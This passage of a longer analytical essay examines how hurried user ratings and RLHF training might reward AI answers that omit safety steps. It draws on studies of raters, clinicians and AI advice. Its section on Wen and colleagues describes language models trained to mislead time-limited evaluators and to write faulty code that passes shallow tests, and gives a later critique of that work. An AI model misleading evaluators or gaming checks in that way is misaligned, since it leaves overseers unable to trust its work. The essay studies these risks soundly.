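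One finding suggests that it is worth distinguishing between kinds of shortcuts. According to Debono and colleagues, a 2020 study by Tucker and others suggests that workarounds can lead to better patient outcomes when staff use them to get past operational failures, such as missing equipment, but are associated with worse outcomes when staff use them to avoid a process.

### Four kinds of skipped step

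A skipped step can be redundant, already covered by another safeguard, useful only in rare cases, or there to protect someone other than the person who skips it. These categories overlap, since a step that is rarely useful can also protect someone else. Four questions help sort them.

An assistant can drop a step that could no longer change anything. If the nurse read the blood result ten minutes ago, asking for it wastes time, but the question is worth asking if the result is from yesterday.

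**Does something else catch the same mistake, and is it working today?** Suppose the pump's software blocks any rate above 10 millimoles an hour. It would stop a nurse who typed 100, but not one who typed 10 when the doctor had ordered 5, so it replaces only part of the check done by a second nurse.

This kind of cover can also disappear without anyone noticing. Koppel and colleagues found nurses who no longer read drug labels because they trusted the scanner, and Clark and colleagues cite pharmacists who skipped checks they thought were the prescriber's job. If the prescriber is relying on the pharmacist to do those checks, they don't get done.

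If nothing else would catch the error, whether a step is worth keeping depends on how bad the harm is and how often the step prevents it. Using the invented figure from earlier, one case of harm in every 2,000 drips started without the second check, and assuming the check takes a minute and always works, the ward spends 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of nursing time, for each case it prevents. That is a good use of time if the harm is a cardiac arrest, but too much if it is a sore arm. Staff should do this calculation when a step is rarely needed, rather than skip the step for that reason alone.

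**Who bears the harm?** When a nurse skips a safety step to save a minute, the patient bears the risk. Even if the nurse correctly judges that risk to be small, the decision to accept it isn't the nurse's alone. Nearly every safety step in a hospital protects someone other than the person performing it, so a shortcut there rarely passes this test. The test is more useful in jobs where people sometimes risk only their own time or property.

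A software developer faces the same questions. Suppose the developer asks an assistant for the command that deletes an unused column from a database. In one answer, the assistant gives the command. In the other, it gives the same command and says to make a backup first. The developer upvotes the shorter answer. Whether that was sensible depends on circumstances that the request may not mention:

| Kind of step | Potassium infusion | Database change | Should the assistant leave it out? |
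|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Asking for a blood result the nurse has just read | Backing up a test database that a script can rebuild in a minute | Yes |
| Already covered | A second check for rates that the pump would block | A manual backup just after an automatic one that someone has tried restoring | Usually, while the other safeguard works |
| Useful only in rare cases | A second check for a permitted but wrong rate | A backup before a type of change that has worked fifty times | Not if the harm is grave |
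| Protects someone else | Telling the next shift when to repeat the blood test | A backup of customers' orders | Not on the user's approval alone |

Debono and colleagues propose a similar traffic-light scheme for hospitals. Staff may use beneficial workarounds under green policies, need a senior colleague's guidance under orange ones, and may not use any workarounds under red ones. This would be clearly better than pretending that nobody departs from procedure. But the scheme assigns a colour to each policy, and the database example shows that the risk of skipping the same step can change within an afternoon. A backup may be redundant at two o'clock, when the work is on the test copy, but by three it may be the only protection for the customers' orders.

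### Why the rating cannot tell them apart

If four developers, one for each row of the table, send the same request, see the same two answers and upvote the shorter one without the backup, the log contains four identical records. A reward model trained on them cannot distinguish the two developers who were right to want the shorter answer from the two who were wrong, so it can only learn to score that answer higher for everyone.

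A developer can infer from a vote whether a user skipped a useless step or a vital one only if users vote differently in the two cases. If they upvote the short answer equally often in both, then by Bayes' rule the vote doesn't change the odds that the step was vital.

Votes probably carry a little information. The Australian nurse who always fetched a colleague for the dangerous drugs might well vote for a reminder about those drugs and against one about milder ones. Suppose that users upvote the short answer 80% of the time when the step is useless and 60% of the time when it matters. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, one upvote raises the probability that the step was useless from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, which is a poor basis for deleting a backup. Thousands of votes would show more precisely how often people prefer the short answer, but the developer would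 still need some other way to find out whether the step had mattered to them.

The conversation sometimes shows whether a step can safely be skipped. A nurse may have typed in the blood result, or a database may have "test" in its name, and a model that reads the whole exchange could learn to leave out the step only in such cases. But people seldom mention that their pump has a rate limit, or that nobody has tried restoring last night's backup. Developers can send disputed steps to experts, but an expert who sees only the request and the two answers lacks these facts too.

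## What a thumbs-up from a hurried user measures

The four developers who upvoted the command without a backup all preferred the shorter answer at that moment. Premise 2 concerns only this momentary approval, while premise 3 concerns how far it differs from considered judgement and from actual harm.

### When approval, judgement and outcome disagree

The nurse approves of Answer A at the end of a night shift. After some sleep and a look at the hospital's incident records, the same nurse might well say that the assistant should have mentioned the second check. But the patient is almost certainly fine, so the hurried approval will seem justified.

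Researchers in Kenya found a similar split among working clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 clinics. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert when something looks seriously wrong. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

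Yet treatment failed within 14 days for only 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The adjusted estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients who triggered red alerts may have been sicker than average. Still, because failure was so rare, most clinicians who dismissed a justified alert probably saw nothing go wrong.

The panel is only a stand-in for considered judgement, since its members were not the clinicians and had no patients waiting. But a developer who went by behaviour alone, and counted only full compliance as approval, would have scored four in five of these alerts as failures, although the panel thought nearly all of them sound.

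### What goes into the vote

A simple way to write approval is:

approval = perceived usefulness − cost of the user's time − harm the user expects to bear

Each term is the user's own estimate at the moment of voting. Nursing time gives a common unit for comparing A with B, again with invented figures. The second check takes one minute. Suppose preventing a cardiac arrest is worth 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes. At one harm in 2,000 drips, each check is worth six minutes, so B is clearly the better answer. The nurse's own share of the harm (the inquiry, the distress) is smaller, say 40 hours.

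| Harm that the nurse counts | Value of the check per drip |
|---|---|
| All of it, at the true rate | 6 minutes |
| Only the nurse's own share | 72 seconds |
| The same, if the nurse also underestimates the rare risk by half | 36 seconds |
| The same, if the nurse also expects to hear of only half the cases | 18 seconds |
| The same, if the nurse also gives half weight to trouble that comes after the shift | 9 seconds |

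A nurse who counted only their own share of the expected harm would still narrowly favour B, because that share is 72 seconds and the work takes a minute. If the nurse also gave less weight to rare, unseen and delayed harms, the expected harm would fall to nine seconds, and they would favour A.

Hurry makes each minute matter more. With three patients waiting, a minute may matter to the nurse as much as two would on a quiet night, and then A wins even at 72 seconds. Experiments would need to test whether deadlines change ratings in this way.

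Most nurses are not selfish, although the formula makes them sound that way. Their concern for the patient can enter the formula through perceived usefulness. A nurse who pictures what a mistyped rate would do will find B more useful, and may count the full six minutes. But the nurse has to picture this in the few seconds before voting.

It is also unclear how much time the nurse would count against B. A nurse who plans to skip the check whatever the assistant says loses only the seconds it takes to read the extra lines, and so can easily vote for B as the more professional answer. The formula shows what the nurse's estimates would have to be for premise 2 to hold, but it doesn't prove the premise.

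### Users in two minds

People also approve of things that are bad for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a social media feed, in which two systems make the user's decisions. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. If not, system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

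While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. System 1 wants one more item with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". The expected number of items in a session, T, and their expected net value to the user, S, are:

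T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the part with p covers those the user consumed only because system 1 kept going. (If S would be negative, the user stays away altogether.)

When v = 1.5 and W = 1, a user with no impulsive side (p = 0) and q = 0.9 consumes ten items on average and gets a net value of 5. A user with p = 0.75 and q = 6/7 also averages ten items, seven by choice and three on impulse, but gets a net value of only 0.5. A platform that records session lengths cannot tell these two users apart. If it makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions grow longer while their value falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. This happens even though the platform in the model wants its users to be happy.

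The nurse's vote is ambiguous in the same way. The nurse might still prefer A after a night's sleep, or might be dismayed to have chosen it. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast chips with salad, which a host can safely refill whenever the bowl is empty. A brief answer to a routine question is often more like salad than chips.

The nurse's situation is worse than the one in the model in two ways. In the model, system 2 decides whether the user comes back, so a platform that serves its users badly eventually loses them. But a nurse who got A and had an uneventful night has no reason to leave. The model also has no patient. Even system 2's preferences are about what is good for the user, and a nurse could reflect carefully and still give too little weight to the patient's risk.

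### What half a million ratings show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied approval directly by analysing 563,612 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. A Claude model read the conversations and graded their potential to distort the user's beliefs (for instance, by confirming a shaky suspicion), value judgements (by declaring who is in the right) and actions (by taking over personal decisions or scripting messages for the user to send).

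Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the text contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, the ratings depended on the type of distortion. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

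The low ratings are less informative than they look, because expressions of regret were among the signs the model searched for. Someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The users with false beliefs had no reason to be dissatisfied, because nothing had yet happened to correct them. A nurse who has come to believe that potassium doesn't need a second check would be in the same position.

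Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour such answers too. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a distorting answer, which they found by telling a model to be decisive and not to ask clarifying questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 under normal conditions, and the researchers picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples. The share of distorting answers barely rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have climbed if the preference model favoured them.

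This is mildly reassuring about premise 4. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not show the leaning found in the raw thumbs. But it didn't correct that leaning either, so a developer who wants fewer such answers has to aim for that specifically. The grading was also noisy. Sharma and colleagues found some answers that gave identical advice but received different grades because one added a phrase like "you know best".

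In one of their examples, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat now and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the decisive answer 0.84 and the other −0.14.

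Many readers will agree with the preference model's scoring here, because an exhausted person who has asked for a decision gains little from being asked to make it themselves. B's question about the blood result serves a purpose, but a preference model that gives closing questions lower scores in general would penalise it too.

This is limited evidence about hurried professionals. The users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might reflect a part that had nothing to do with the distortion. They saw no alternative answers, so they may have liked these conversations for their topic or warmth. The distortions also occurred mostly in personal conversations. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude use, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% in software development.

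Most of these users were presumably asking about their own lives, so they stood to bear much of the harm themselves, and they still approved. The nurse has less reason to notice mistakes, because they fall on a patient, and this difference strengthens the argument. The study makes it plausible that approval can favour answers that serve people badly, but it provides little evidence about whether professionals approve of answers that leave out safety steps.

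### Who rates and who stays silent

Anthropic cautions in its account of the research that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the data probably contains too many very good and very bad ones. Ratings can also be rare at work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 professional developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated around 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work.

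If so, the people with the least time are the least likely to vote, and thumbs data may come mostly from users who are not in a hurry. That would weaken premise 2 for explicit feedback. Annoyance could have the opposite effect, if hurried users who get an unwanted question are the most likely to click. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites earlier findings that explicit feedback over-represents more expressive people, and that users are reluctant to give it in complex tasks.

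Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose that 10,000 nurses see both answers, half of them hurried, and that 80% of the hurried nurses and 40% of the others prefer A. Overall, 60% prefer A. Now suppose that 0.6% vote, as at Google. If the unhurried nurses are three times as likely to vote as the hurried ones, A gets 30 of the 60 votes, which is a tie. If the hurried nurses are three times as likely to vote, A gets 42 votes, or 70%.

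Implicit feedback includes more of the hurried users, but it misses problems they don't mention. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Only 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. In one common type, the assistant gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

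Part of this silence arose because most of the conversations consisted of a single request and its answer, so those users never wrote anything that could have shown displeasure. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The assistants were also older models, from 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests and found far fewer failures, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

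Nurses are especially unlikely to complain about a missing safety step, so if B, the safer answer, annoys even a few of them enough to reply, the only visible dissatisfaction in the data will be with B.

### Do professionals want the checks?

There is some evidence against premise 2. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a rollout of AI Consult that preceded the Kenyan trial, at 15 of the same clinics. In an anonymous survey, every responding clinician who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. These clinicians were busy, and the tool they praised is designed to interrupt them when they may be making a mistake.

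But the alerts changed their behaviour little at first. During the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts corrected only slightly more of the serious problems than colleagues whose alerts ran hidden in the background. Clinicians left substantially fewer red alerts unresolved only after managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching people and showing them how they ranked against their peers. The survey is also not independent, since OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, the results suggest that professionals can approve of a check and not act on it, like the nurse who upvotes B and starts the drip alone. In that case, explicit feedback would favour keeping the safety step, but implicit feedback would count against it.

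The AI Consult team did remove some prompts in response to clinicians' reactions. In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. The team thought the alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have disrupted the clinics' way of working too much, so it set a more lenient threshold. This is a small, manual version of the process that premise 4 describes. The decision was probably sensible, because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, and people who knew the clinics made it deliberately. Training a reward model on the same complaints would not involve that judgment.

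Users approve of a check most readily when they see it catch something. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her detect an infant's heart defect, which she would have missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Most checks find nothing, though, and give users no such catch to remember.

Software engineers in the car industry also seem to value checking. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) reports on a two-week pilot in which nine developers at the automotive company AUMOVIO used a coding assistant on their own production work. The assistant had tools for generating code, editing it, and checking it against rules inspired by automotive standards. When asked which tool they used most, developers could choose more than one. Of their ten answers, four were for the checking tool, called "verify", and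 three were for each of the others. Some developers also ran verify on human-written code.

Verify was the most-used tool, but only by one answer. Zinovyeva and colleagues treat only large gaps as informative because they had so few participants, and they had no usage logs to check the developers' reports against. The safest reading is that these developers used checking about as much as generation, which is still more than we would expect from premise 2.

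Six of the eight respondents also preferred the faster configuration, which included models with response times of roughly 15 to 29 seconds, over one that took 85 to 94 seconds. Speed may not be the whole reason, because the configurations also adapted the model to automotive code in different ways. Users who prefer faster responses may also still want a check.

The approval formula suggests that car software might be a favourable case because reviewers examine every change before the company accepts it. A developer who skips a check can expect the problem to come back soon and take up their time. The nurse has no such reviewer. The developers could also choose when to run verify, whereas the nurse asked for a rate and got a question as well. A nurse who would gladly press a button to have an order checked might still vote against an answer that raises the check unasked. Premise 2 could therefore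 be true of unrequested reminders but false of checks that people request.

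## How time limits and incentives change ratings

The nurse who upvoted Answer A may have read the line in Answer B about the second nurse and not wanted it, or may have found the same rate in both answers and voted without reading the rest. The log entry would be the same in either case. Making the line stand out on the screen might lead a nurse who missed it to choose B, but a nurse who read it and disliked it would still vote for A. Hurry could cause either behavior, and most experiments on hurried people study failures to notice.

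### When a check is worth the rater's time

Satisficing means taking the first adequate answer when looking for a better one takes a lot of effort. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term, and in 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to survey respondents. Answering a question carefully involves working out what it means, searching memory, forming a judgement and reporting it. Satisficing respondents do all of this carelessly, or skip the search and the judgement altogether. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task was hard and when the respondent had less ability or motivation.

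People who rate AI outputs probably do the same. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, discuss raters who tire during a session and raters who "straightline", giving the same response whatever they are shown. They knew of no study that had measured how much fatigue and straightlining distort this kind of feedback.

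A simple model shows when a rater would bother to check an answer before voting. The rater checks if

p × d × G > w × t

where p is the chance, in the rater's view, that the answer has a serious flaw, d is the chance that a check would find it, G is what the rater gains by finding it, t is the number of minutes the check takes, and w is what a minute is worth. The approval formula described what users make of an answer they have read. This one concerns whether they read it closely at all.

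Take a paid rater who earns 30 cents a minute and would need two minutes to compare a potassium answer with a hospital guideline. Suppose that one answer in ten has a serious flaw, that a check finds it 80% of the time, and that auditors review every rating and dock $10 for a missed flaw. (All these figures are invented.)

| Situation | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Does the rater check? |
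|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 cents | 60 cents | Yes |
| A minute is worth twice as much | 80 cents | $1.20 | No |
| Auditors review one rating in ten | 8 cents | 60 cents | No |
| Nobody penalises missed flaws | 0 | 60 cents | No |

In the third case, the rater would still spend up to 16 seconds on a check, enough for a glance. In the last case, lowering the value of the rater's time doesn't help, because even a very short check loses the rater more than it gains.

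The model also suggests that raising pay can make raters check less. If they earn a fixed amount per answer, doubling that amount doubles the earnings they give up for each minute spent checking. Higher pay also gives them more reason to keep the job, which encourages checking, but only if someone reviews the quality of their work.

Some users describe their own habits in similar terms. In interviews reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the consequences they expected if it was wrong, and 11% said they never verified anything. One participant said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". That could work for an absurd infusion rate, but it is much less likely to work for Answer A, where everything on the screen is correct and p therefore seems close to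 zero.

### Paid raters and practitioners

The professional raters who produce most preference data work to a schedule. According to Lambert, data companies typically deliver ratings in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a smaller contract, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Individual ratings seem to be checked with varying care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks.

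*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, warns that payment schemes can reward speed over accuracy and put careful workers at a disadvantage. It also cites evidence that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance and satisfaction, and that long sessions without breaks make responses more erratic. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with higher pay for harder items.

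The largest recent experiment on this question, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested effort and bonuses rather than time limits. It had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. All the workers had to mark wrong figures, and half also had to type in the right ones.

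Workers who had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for workers without the extra work) because they also raised fewer false alarms. The nurse faces a similar choice, since one of the two responses brings extra work. But it isn't clear whether workers spotted errors and let them go, or looked less hard because finding one would mean more work. Either way, the obvious remedy is to make both responses require the same effort from the rater.

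Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it made no clear difference. The effort model would predict this. If careful work raised someone's chance of the bonus from 10% to 30%, it would earn them an extra 15 pence on average, or 1.5 pence for each table, which took nearly a minute. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best.

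The kinds of error people caught give some support to the second explanation. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. People missed these errors because they didn't notice them, and more money or time would probably not help. A rater who doesn't know that potassium needs a second check has the same problem, and needs instructions or medical training.

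Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse how a company can reward effort that it can't see. The company mixes in "golden questions", whose right answers it already knows, and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them. These questions should have answers that are almost beyond dispute and should look like the ordinary ones, so that raters can't save their effort for them. They find that, because raters adjust their effort to the test, the scheme improves only at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, rather than exponentially as in ordinary statistical testing.

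A golden question could pair A with B and count B as correct. That would teach paid raters to look for the second check and give even those who found it fussy a reason to vote for B. But it works only for omissions the developer has already thought of.

Consistency checks are weaker when raters are in a hurry. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether raters agree with themselves, because experts and raters can legitimately prefer different answers. But a rater who always picks the answer with fewer instructions would pass this check. Measuring agreement between raters has a similar weakness, because a whole team in a hurry may prefer the answer with fewer instructions.

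A nurse rating a chatbot gets no bonus, takes no test and gains almost nothing from the vote itself. The nurse is also short of time, because patients are waiting and colleagues may see that a medicine is late, as they could on one of the Australian wards. Under the model, then, the nurse won't check anything for the sake of the rating. But the nurse may check for the patient's sake, and that check can then inform the vote. The nurse may also know the ward's limit by heart and need only seconds to check. A hurried practitioner could easily judge the rate better than a paid rater with two minutes and no training.

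The comparison may go the other way for the second check, because a paid rater who votes for B only has to read it and will never need to find a colleague at three in the morning. Paid raters therefore have less reason than nurses to dislike safety steps, even if they are just as likely to miss them.

### Why more time can make ratings worse

Liu, Cai and colleagues model careless rating in a way that helps to separate the two effects. In one version of their model, a rater pays attention with probability θ and otherwise votes at random. Applied to A and B, if a share b of attentive raters prefer B, then

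share of votes for B = θb + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer B, and inattentive raters split evenly. If only 30% of raters pay attention, B gets 59% of the votes, so it still wins, but by less than it should. If more time raises attention to 90%, B gets 77%. Now suppose only 30% of attentive raters prefer B, because most don't want the extra work. B then gets 44% of the votes when 30% of raters pay attention and 32% when 90% do. In this case, extra time makes the data worse for the patient, because more raters read the line they dislike.

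For premise 2, this means that if hurried nurses merely fail to read B's extra lines, their votes are mostly noise, which no longer rewards the assistant for keeping the second check but doesn't teach it to drop the check either. The votes push the assistant towards A only if enough nurses notice the difference, or something that goes with it, such as B's length, and prefer A for that reason.

Real inattentive raters don't choose at random. Lambert lists several biases known from preference data. One is that the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice, so B's question and reminder, which come after the rate, would count for little. Another bias favors long answers, which would help B with raters who judge by appearance.

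An experiment could separate the effect of time limits from that of incentives by asking hurried raters to compare two responses, one that includes a safety step and one that skips it, and highlighting the difference for half of the raters. If highlighting moved votes toward the response with the safety step, the other raters had been missing the step, and a clearer display would help. If it moved votes toward the response without it, the developer would need a different source of judgement about that step, such as specialists who aren't working through a queue or ratings collected after the outcome is known.

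### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

In the best-known experiment on time-limited evaluators, the evaluators failed to notice errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

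In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They saw the story and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement on a story and $1.50 for a wrong one.

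Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their outputs more often. The researchers also looked at cases where the models were wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
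| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). But the stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people can't read properly in three minutes. In the effort model's terms, G was high enough, but the time limit ruled out the check that would have worked.

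The programming reward is the part of the experiment closest to a feedback loop between hurried checking and training. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they imitated this shallow checking in training by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model was better at passing shallow checks, and some of its faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

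Later work has weakened the paper's main claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so its scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was correct.

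They reran the experiment with the full text given to both models, using a newer model that could fit it. Training on general chat preferences then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two set-ups, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text. They still think training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

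This criticism doesn't change the finding that people working under a time limit accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong story answers even before RLHF, so motivated evaluators can miss many errors. The flaw that Chandna and colleagues found also resembles a real condition of user feedback, since a reward model trained on nurses' votes is seldom given the patient's chart either.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the error came from hurry. One of their reward models was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. The remedy for the errors they observed is to give evaluators enough time and material to check the answer, and to give the reward model the same material.

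### Following AI advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The main experiment varied time pressure by showing on-screen timers to half of its 316 participants.

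Among people who saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, timers raised the share of wrong or second-best suggestions they followed from 41% to 59%. People who had to decide before seeing the suggestion followed 36% of such suggestions without timers and 44% with them. With timers, people who decided first took 55 seconds per alien, compared with 41 seconds for those who saw the suggestion first.

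This is another failure to notice, because nobody wanted to give an alien the wrong medicine. One remedy may be to ask users to record their own judgment before they see the answer. For example, a nurse might have to enter which checks the drip needs before seeing the rate, though a nurse with three patients waiting would probably resent the extra step.

Participants had good reason to rely more on the AI under time pressure. Time limits lowered accuracy only from 77% to 74% for those who saw the AI's suggestion first, but from 66% to 51% for those without any AI. Trusting advice more is a sensible way to meet a deadline when the advice is usually good, but it causes problems in the rare cases when the advice is bad.

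In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off for the same participants and found no significant rise in reliance on bad suggestions when the timer was on. People who had worked under the timer seem to have kept working fast after it was turned off. If nurses do this too, comparing their ratings from busy and quiet shifts would understate the effect of hurry.

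Results were more mixed for professionals under a countdown. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had ten seconds. In about 7% of assessments, both with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each), an expert who had been on the right side of a 25% clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side.

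Time pressure did not make the experts give way to the AI more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Across all images, they also relied on the AI somewhat more under the countdown. More experienced participants relied on it less. As in the alien study, the AI improved performance overall. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pressure in pathology comes from the number of cases, which a ten-second timer may imitate badly.

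More time does not always make people more sceptical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support for medical emergencies, cites an experiment in which people given longer to decide were more likely to switch from their first choice to the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The effort model can fit these results if d is small, because people who have no good way to check an answer may spend the extra time convincing themselves it is right.

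All of these experiments involved bad advice that people could have rejected. None measured how people rated a correct answer that left out a safety step, an omission that is probably harder to notice.

### Doctors who send or edit AI drafts

Doctors' replies to patients are closer to ordinary work. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

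The doctors most likely failed to notice the errors, since a doctor has no reason to want a patient to receive wrong information. If so, drafts should mark which statements the doctor needs to verify, and doctors need time to verify them. The experiment did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show how much more time would help. It does show that implicit feedback can mislead, because a developer who counted every unedited draft as a success would have rewarded the errors.

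Doctors in real clinics seem less passive. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending. The drafts did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural American health system and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. If correcting a draft takes that long, doctors in a hurry have a reason to let small problems pass, like the workers who had to type in the right figure.

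The review also found that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing is presumably cutting. Developers can learn more from cuts than from votes, because a doctor who deletes "have you had a blood test since starting this medicine?" has almost certainly read it, whereas a doctor who sends a draft that never contained the question may not have thought of it. But neither a deletion nor a vote shows whether the question was redundant.

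## How training magnifies a small preference for skipped steps

According to Premise 4, training on users' approval raises the omission rate. If 58% of votes went to Answer A, the shorter potassium answer, standard training can make the assistant leave out the second check much more than 58% of the time. This is because training pushes the assistant towards whichever answer scores higher, and a slight lead in votes is enough for a higher score.

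### From votes to a reward gap

Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version that language-model developers use. Applied to the nurse's two answers, it is:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater who sees both answers prefers A. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Solving for that difference gives the reward gap:

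r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is short for P(A beats B) and ln is the natural logarithm.

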